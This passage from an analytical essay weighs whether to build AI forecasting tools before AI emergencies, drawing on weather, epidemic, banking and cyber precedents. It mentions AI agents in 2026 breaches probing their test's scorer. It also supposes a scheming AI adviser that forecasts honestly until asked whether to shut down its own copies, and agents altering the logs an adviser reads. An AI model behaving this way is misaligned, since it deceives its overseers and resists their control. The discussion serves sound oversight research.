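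Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out another limit of ForecastBench. The benchmark includes only yes/no questions, while leaders often need a range of outcomes and the reasons behind it. Broad questions about AI strategy are harder still. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that working out which AI capabilities will arrive first is more like a research project than a few hours of forecasting.

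There is some evidence that AI can help people as well as compete with them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses and outside research, cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. This makes it reasonable to expect epistemic AI to help with short, well-defined questions in an emergency. But the study did not measure decisions, and nobody has shown that epistemic AI can choose well between two courses of action.

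### How much warning there might be

The people containing the agents in the 2026 breaches had to act within hours. Other emergencies might unfold more slowly. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk by the head of a company that makes AI research tools, suggests, as a guess, that there might be only 6 to 12 months between AI taking over AI research and AI far surpassing human abilities.

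A forecasting service that was already running could also give decision makers more notice of critical moments. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* proposes a permanent centre that would constantly update its forecasts for this purpose.

The tools would arrive too late if AI changed little until a sudden breakthrough made it vastly more capable. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this a "silent intelligence explosion" and says that preparing to automate safety research would be especially important then. It calls this path unlikely, because technology rarely advances in such large jumps. The forecasting results also make this less of a concern, since AI tools can evidently be useful before such a breakthrough.

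### What changes if AI can build the tools

Forethought recommends building early, but it also raises the strongest objection to doing so. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that as AI automates research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of the underlying models. Now it is increasingly the effort of developing tools that use them, and automation would remove much of that effort.

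Some of the ten best forecasting bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Among builders who answered a survey, time spent had almost no correlation with score.

Bots also go out of date. In that tournament, a good scaffold (the program that guides a model through research and forecasting) added 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that new models without scaffolds were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a new model without a scaffold catches up with an older model that has one in roughly six to twelve months. A government that paid for an elaborate tool three years before an emergency would probably have wasted most of the money.

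Faster software development doesn't speed up legal agreements or make officials quicker to trust a new source. Forethought expects the remaining bottlenecks to be computing power, adoption and trust, and "ground truth", a way to tell whether a tool's answers are right. Automation could also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. That would shorten the warning time but not the slow human steps, which strengthens the case for starting those steps early.

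Getting people to use the tools may take longest. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* notes that Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. Powerful people may dislike having their judgement scored. They may also see little use in someone's average record for a single high-stakes choice, or want advice rather than predictions. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting did because people are already used to scoring AI systems, and the systems' advantages will eventually be hard to ignore.

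Building some software early is still useful because officials can't practise with a tool that doesn't exist. The software can be cheap, and its builders should expect to throw it away. Forethought's *Design sketches* suggests smaller parts that people could build now, such as a tool that checks whether a forecasting question captures what the person asking it meant.

### A timetable for one tool

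Suppose a government wants a system that forecasts what AI agents will do after a breach. These figures are invented, and each step starts only after the previous one is finished.

| Step | Weeks | Weeks if AI writes the software |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 26 | 26 |
| Software | 8 | 1 |
| Verification | 52 | 52 |
| User training | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 98 | 91 |

Writing the software eight times faster shortens the project by only 7%. If programmers could work while the lawyers negotiated over data, the project would take 90 weeks with either kind of software, so faster coding would save no time. Training users during verification would save more, cutting the original total to 86 weeks.

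None of these totals fits within a warning period of 6 to 12 months, let alone a few hours. If the data agreements and trained users were already in place, the government would only need to obtain and verify the software. Verification would then be the obstacle, because a new system has no track record, even if its users have spent years with an older one.

### Can past questions replace a year of waiting?

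A developer can test a new system on questions whose answers are known, giving it only the information available before the event. The system could answer a thousand such questions in a day. The hurricane centre tested DeepMind's model in much the same way, on past storms.

Language models are hard to test on past events because they may already have access to the answers. A model may have read about the event during training, and its search tool may find an article that someone updated afterwards. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models were asked to pretend they didn't know the outcome. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example,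 an 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04.

Leaks like these may explain some impressive results. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952, but an informal check on different questions did not reproduce its lead. Another scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers also compared it with market prices on 64 live questions, but said that was too few to tell which was more accurate.

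Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing only on events that happened after the model's training data ends. If the data ends in January and the test is in July, that leaves six months of events, which is enough to test forecasts a few weeks ahead but not two years ahead. An older model would allow longer tests, but models forecast less well as their knowledge ages. In one test, accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

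Finnveden suggests training models on data in date order, so that developers have versions whose knowledge stops at many different dates. Developers would have to commit to this before a large training run began, and would first need smaller trials to make sure it didn't weaken the model. Because this takes time, such models are among the components worth preparing now.

Short-range forecasts are quick to check even without past questions. ForecastBench gives provisional scores about ten days after a submission and a full ranking after 50 days. If quicker checking cut verification from 52 weeks to four, the timetable with AI-written software would fall from 91 weeks to 43, which fits a twelve-month warning but not a six-month one. With data access and training already in place, it would fall to five weeks.

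Conditional forecasts benefit less. If the company cuts its agents off, nobody learns what they would have done if it had waited, so nobody can fully check the forecast, using either old questions or new ones.

### Misplaced trust and undetected errors

Building early could leave people attached to a bad tool, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain more trust. A mediocre early product may also recommend itself over better rivals. A ministry that had trained 2,000 staff on such a product would be reluctant to retrain them on another.

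Forethought replies that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, so it might as well be built by people who worry about the problem. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather build nothing, but it doesn't help a ministry decide when to commit to a product. A ministry would be safer teaching staff to frame questions and check answers with any tool, and comparing products again every few months. Forethought also recommends open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggests that groups that can't afford to build the best tools could publish evaluations of them instead.

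The other main danger is a tool that steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing. If developers reward a model for answers that people find helpful, it may learn to be persuasive instead of accurate. The risk is lowest for short-range forecasts, which can soon be checked, and high for long-range forecasts and philosophical questions, such as whether an AI system can suffer. Finnveden proposes experiments in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can, to see whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could fool us too.

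He adds that such an AI might mislead people even about the near future in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognise. It could give honest forecasts on a thousand ordinary questions and a false one when asked whether to shut down its own copies, so a good record can't rule this out. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a similar problem when they relied on one of the models involved to analyse the evidence. Asking models from several developers would help, unless they all made the same mistake.

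Qureshi considers three more general objections.

Qureshi accepts that companies may build some of these tools anyway, especially for profitable uses such as trading. Results from 2026 support this, since forecasting startups are already betting on prediction markets. But traders have no reason to negotiate a health ministry's data agreements, so the market is likely to supply software and neglect much of the other preparation.

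Work on forecasting might also speed up dangerous AI. Qureshi replies that the effect would be tiny compared with that of the billions of dollars already going into AI development, and that people can choose safer projects such as fact-checking. The reply is persuasive for preparations such as data agreements and staff training, which hardly advance AI.

People might also use better forecasts to do harm. Qureshi replies that few people have malicious aims, but a single group with exclusive access could still do a great deal of damage. Qureshi therefore also wants the tools to be widely available.

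The supporters disagree about how much effort the work deserves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would like around 30% of people working to reduce existential risk to focus on useful AI applications, a category broader than epistemic AI. Qureshi suggests a few hundred people for now, because nobody is sure which projects will help.

### The historical cases behind each premise

| Premise | Case that supports it | Case that counts against it |
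|---|---|---|
| Epistemic AI would improve some emergency decisions | Britain in March 2020, where advice changed once hospital figures arrived | Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had most of the data and did not act |
| Warning time may be shorter than the longest lead time | US repo data, which took 13 years to complete | The 2009 bank stress test, finished in about ten weeks |
| Slow components can be built now without going stale | The hurricane archive, which helped to train and test an AI model decades later | RAND's bomber-base study, which needed redoing almost at once |
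| Building early does not cost more than it gains | FluSight, whose organisers helped to launch the COVID-19 Forecast Hub | The health security index, which people trusted before anyone had shown that it predicted much |

The stress test is weaker evidence against early preparation than it looks, because the examiners and their legal powers were already in place. Silicon Valley Bank is stronger evidence, because even a perfect forecast would not have helped supervisors who were unwilling to use it. The same might be true of an AI company reluctant to stop a profitable test.

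RAND's experience supports spending money early on people and data instead of finished tools. Its recommendations soon went out of date, but the same analysts could start on the new problem immediately because they already knew the bases, the aircraft and the method.

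## Where the weather, pandemic and financial precedents break down for AI

Part of the case for preparing early comes from hurricanes, epidemics and banking crises, and AI emergencies differ from all three. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed attempts to predict when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They think historical analogies have limited value because such AI would be unprecedented, yet they compare AI forecasting with the early days of climate projection and pandemic modelling, and want monitoring that works more like quantitative finance. They also urge governments to plan for advanced AI without first agreeing how likely it is, as governments would for a war over Taiwan.

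These positions are compatible, because a precedent can be useless for estimating probabilities and still show how long it takes to negotiate access to data. A difference between AI and the precedents may invalidate one lesson but not another, so it makes sense to consider the differences one at a time.

### Too few emergencies to test a forecaster

Suppose a ministry knows that its advisers are right 70% of the time about whether an AI incident will spread, and a developer claims that a new system is right 90% of the time. The ministry will accept a 5% risk of believing the claim when the system is no better than its advisers. It also wants an 80% chance of confirming the claim if it is true. The usual approximation for the number of incidents it needs is:

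n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% chance of accepting a system that is no better than the advisers and an 80% chance of accepting one that is as good as claimed. If the advisers are right 70% of the time and the system 90%, the approximation gives about 25 independent events. If the advisers are right 80% of the time, it gives 83. In practice, the ministry could score 28 forecasts and accept the claim if the system is wrong no more than four times. A system that is right 70% of the time would pass this test 4.7% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time would pass 86% of the time.

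At two emergencies a year, 25 events would take more than 12 years. Near misses are more common, and OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. But if one model caused many of those incidents during similar tests, a forecaster who misunderstands that model will be wrong about most of them. A standard correction, which also appears in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), gives the number of independent events that n related ones are worth:

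effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two near misses. If ρ is only 0.03, 100 near misses provide about as much information as 25 independent events. If ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much as nine, and no number of near misses would provide more information than ten independent events.

Ordinary forecasting questions are plentiful, but success on them may not carry over to emergencies. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Averages can also hide poor performance on emergency questions. A system that correctly answers 92% of 980 routine questions but only 50% of 20 emergency questions is still right 91% of the time overall.

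Early preparation can't give a ministry the kind of record that hurricane forecasters have, which weakens any argument that relies on hurricanes or FluSight. But the lack of such a record is also a reason to start recording forecasts soon, because nobody can honestly forecast an incident that is already over. Drills can supply extra events, although the person who writes a drill also decides which answer is right.

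### No equations for AI development

Weather forecasters start from the present state of the atmosphere and calculate what happens next. The equations they use express the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water vapour (Pu and Kalnay, 2018). Forecasts still go wrong, partly because nobody can measure the present state perfectly, but the equations don't change from one year to the next.

Epidemiologists have equations too. In the simplest common model, people are susceptible (S), infected (I) or removed (R), meaning recovered or dead:

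dS/dt = −αSI,  dI/dt = αSI − βI,  dR/dt = βI

The contact rate α governs how fast infected people infect susceptible ones, and β is the rate at which they stop being infectious. Infections grow while αS is larger than β, where S is the susceptible population. This growth is hard to forecast because α depends on people's behaviour, which may change within days. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who lead the Carnegie Mellon group that won several FluSight seasons, write in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that government forecasting exercises had concentrated on the pathogen and given behaviour a secondary role, if any, and that public data don't measure many relevant kinds of behaviour, such as whether people follow official advice.

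AI researchers have a few regularities instead of a theory. Measured performance has improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power and data. But some models that use this trend to predict when AI will reach human level need an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions that found no distinguishable difference between those of experts and non-experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes plausible scenarios for 2030 ranging from a plateau near present capabilities to dramatic acceleration. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), reliable forecasting is especially hard when AI systems help to improve AI.

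Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts well without solving the equations of atmospheric physics, but it learned from decades of weather records that physics-based models helped produce. People who forecast AI have no such equations and no comparable archive.

The people handling an emergency may not need a theory of AI progress. Whether AI agents will reach a hospital's backup server by noon depends on their permissions, the layout of the network and what they have done so far, all of which engineers can examine. The lack of such a theory is a good reason not to spend much on forecasts of AI capabilities in 2035, but it hardly weakens the case for preparing tools to trace an intrusion.

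### Forecasts that change what they predict

An epidemic can shrink when people read a forecast and stay at home, whereas an advisory doesn't change a storm's course. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) added this response to the three equations above by letting the contact rate fall as infections, or forecast infections, rose. With the paper's starting values and no change in behaviour, about 67% of people would be infected at the peak. The peak was about 8% lower when people responded to current infections and about 12% lower when they responded to the forecast peak.

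In an epidemic model by Record and Pershing, forecasts that were too high reduced the peak further if people reacted quickly, while forecasts that were too low made it worse. They ask whether publishing an overly gloomy forecast could be better, but note that people's trust depends on earlier forecasts. The model can't answer this because it assumes that people cut their contacts more when the numbers are worse. In reality, people may ignore a forecaster who keeps exaggerating.

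Feedback can even make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose a company will stop a test of its agents if the forecast chance of a break-out is 50% or more. The real chance is 60% if the test continues and 10% if it stops. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the company stops the test and the chance falls to 10%. If she publishes 10%, the test continues and the chance is 60%. No single number she publishes can be correct. She can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 60% if the test continues and 10% if it stops. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of this kind because they show what a decision would change, but only the forecast for the option the company chooses can be checked against the outcome.

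Firms and states respond to forecasts as well. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubled regularly. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, which Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A published forecast that a rival country will soon have a dangerous AI capability might similarly persuade a government to hurry its own companies. AI agents might react too, since those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test's scorer worked.

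Forecasts about AI can change the events they predict, as forecasts of epidemics and financial crises can, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. In 2008 American regulators hesitated to ask Lehman for data because the request might have started a panic. This feedback makes any forecasting record harder to interpret, which weakens the case for relying on one, but it also strengthens the case for agreeing in advance who will see a forecast first and when to publish it. Officials who have to settle these questions during an emergency may keep a useful warning secret, or release it before anyone is ready to act.

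### When the adviser shares the fault

If a hospital keeps its main and backup generators in the same basement, one flood can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two advisers misses a danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If 30% of each adviser's misses come from a cause they share, both miss it about 3.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.07²).

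An AI adviser may also run on the same model as the agents it is supposed to assess. A hurricane can cut the power to a forecasting office, but it has no design in common with the weather model. An adviser that shares the agents' model might miss a problem because it would consider their behaviour normal, and if the company had to switch off the model to stop them, it would lose its adviser at the same moment. The agents might also alter the logs the adviser reads.

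Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether AI systems from different developers make independent mistakes. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 questions whose answers were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Given that correlation, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

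The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the shared faults, because two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50% and be wrong by the same amount. The models were also fairly old, and the human comparison came from a different study. But newer tests also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

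Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Choosing models that make different mistakes helps more. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it from the best combination reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The sample was too small to measure the gains precisely. Even so, a ministry could use the same method to choose which models to consult, if it had already collected and scored their forecasts.

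Epidemic modellers also share mistakes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining infectious disease models improved on a baseline by 34%, when even weak models with independent errors should have achieved 97%. The 97% figure is too high, because averaging independent forecasts usually divides the typical error by the square root of the number of forecasts, not by the number itself. The corrected figure would still be above 80%.

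Even research on AI forecasting can be affected by faults that AI models share. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prose in the RAND report, and the human researchers had to correct citations to papers that didn't exist. They found no consistent slant in the errors but kept watching for blind spots that the models might share.

The case for relying only on an AI adviser is weaker when the adviser can fail from the same cause as the crisis. That is a reason to prepare an alternative early, such as a model from another developer on separate computers. Hugging Face's staff saw the need for one when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. Some analysts should also be able to work from the raw logs without any AI.

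### Data inside companies and states

Banks before 2008 are a much closer precedent than storms for who holds the information, because banks had details that regulators lacked. AI companies likewise hold the records that outsiders would most want. Sarma and colleagues say the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research is in companies' internal productivity figures and code records. A company may be reluctant to share these if its competitors don't, so the RAND researchers suggest that a trusted consortium might collect them.

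Outsiders can't always rely on public tests instead. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done. Outsiders could no longer treat the test as fully independent, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the answers.

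Governments can order companies to report, but this is slow in a crisis. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani describe how the US government required its roughly 6,000 hospitals to report dozens of figures about COVID-19 when many were already overstretched. Compliance did not become nearly universal until December 2020. Far fewer companies build the most advanced AI models, which should make this easier. But some of them answer to rival governments, and the US cannot compel a Chinese laboratory to hand over its records. AI companies also lack the long experience with examiners that banks had.

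Rosenfeld and Tibshirani propose a system for medical records that might suit AI companies. Each hospital would keep its records, run an agreed query on them every day and send back only the totals. Once the system exists, officials could approve and send out a new query overnight. In an AI version, each company might report how many of its agents had contacted a computer outside their permitted list. The totals would reveal no trade secrets, but a company that had missed a breach would report zero, so inspectors would still have to check some of the logs.

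Private ownership strengthens the case for early preparation more than any other difference between AI and these precedents. American regulators took 13 years to complete their data on repos, even though they already supervised that market.

### Records that go stale

Forecasting records for AI become less useful because both the forecasters and the systems they forecast keep changing. Four leading developers released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, while Sarma and colleagues were writing. Tests also become outdated as models improve. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert level of about 90%. The test soon no longer distinguished between the best models.

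If evidence about AI incidents loses half its value every six months, much faster than hurricane records do, an evaluator who scores ten independent forecasts a year will never have a record equivalent to more than about seven fresh forecasts. To keep the equivalent of 25, she would need about 35 new events a year.

This weakens the case for building finished tools and detailed scenarios early, as RAND found when its bomber-base study went out of date. The incidents are still worth archiving. A score applies only to the model version tested, but evaluators can reuse an old question on a new model if the answer hasn't leaked into its training data. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want evaluators to strictly control access to some test questions.

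### Are there closer precedents?

Other fields resemble AI emergencies more closely. The entries in this comparison are rough judgements.

| Precedent | Chances to test forecasters | Can a forecast change the outcome? | Who holds the data? | Can advisers share the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Hundreds of forecasts a year | No | Mostly public agencies | No |
| Epidemics | Yearly for influenza, rare for pandemics | Yes | Hospitals and health agencies | Rarely |
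| Banking crises | Rare | Yes | Banks | Yes, through shared risk models |
| Surprise attacks | Rare | Yes | Rival states | Yes, through deceived sources |
| Nuclear crises | Very rare | Yes | Rival states | Yes, through faulty warning systems |
| Computer intrusions | Many small ones, few large ones | Yes | Victims and software companies | Yes, through shared software |
| AI emergencies | Few so far | Yes | AI companies and states | Yes, through shared models |

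Intelligence agencies have long tried to warn of surprise attacks with little data and an opponent who hides. In her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed how hard it was to tell real signs of an attack from misleading ones. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued that a more sensitive warning system also raises more false alarms, which make people less inclined to respond. If a real emergency begins in one week out of 100, and a system detects 90% of emergencies but also raises an alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, only about 15% of its alarms will be real. A warning that leads the attacker to call off the attack will also look like a false alarm.

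Albert Wohlstetter's team dealt with false alarms by choosing a response that would do little harm if the alarm was wrong. They were willing to have bombers leave their bases unnecessarily two or three times a year. A company could similarly design its systems to let it suspend a group of agents for an hour without losing their work.

Like AI crises, nuclear crises involve secrecy, short deadlines and a lack of past cases. A 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment gives some idea of how leaders might use an AI adviser. Players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Leaders who had practised with the system might have been quicker, or might have trusted it too readily. Holmes and Wheeler think unemotional AI analysis could help leaders understand an opponent and show restraint, while critics fear that vivid simulations would make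 escalation seem more likely. Nobody can test either view in a real nuclear crisis.

Computer-security response is probably the closest precedent for AI, because intrusions are common, attackers adapt, and the evidence is on private machines. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet. Programmers at several universities already had the expertise to improvise the first countermeasures within hours, but many administrators had disconnected their computers to escape the worm and so didn't receive the emailed instructions. The US government then funded a permanent coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon.

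Security tools can also cause emergencies. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Cybersecurity is a weaker precedent for the worst AI emergencies, because security teams normally expect to recover their systems and learn from what happened.

### Which lessons survive

Agreements on data access and legal authority are still worth making before an AI crisis, despite all the differences from the precedents. Rare events, missing theory and feedback don't make them quicker to negotiate, and competition between companies makes them slower. They also go out of date more slowly than software, as long as they cover any model a company runs and not just the current one.

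People who know the systems and one another are still worth having in place before a crisis, although they need regular practice because the systems change. They can also keep working if the AI adviser fails or shares a fault with the agents. They need a way to reach decision makers that doesn't depend on the affected network.

The lesson about verification still applies to AI, but in a weaker form. Forecasters should still record their forecasts, and the conditions attached to them, before the outcome is known. But a good average score is not enough reason to trust a forecast in a rare emergency, so decision makers also need another check, such as the raw logs, a second model that tends to make different mistakes, or a small, reversible step.

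Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect human-level AI within one to four years. If these forecasters are right, governments would have to complete much of the proposed work far faster than planned, and some of it might come too late.
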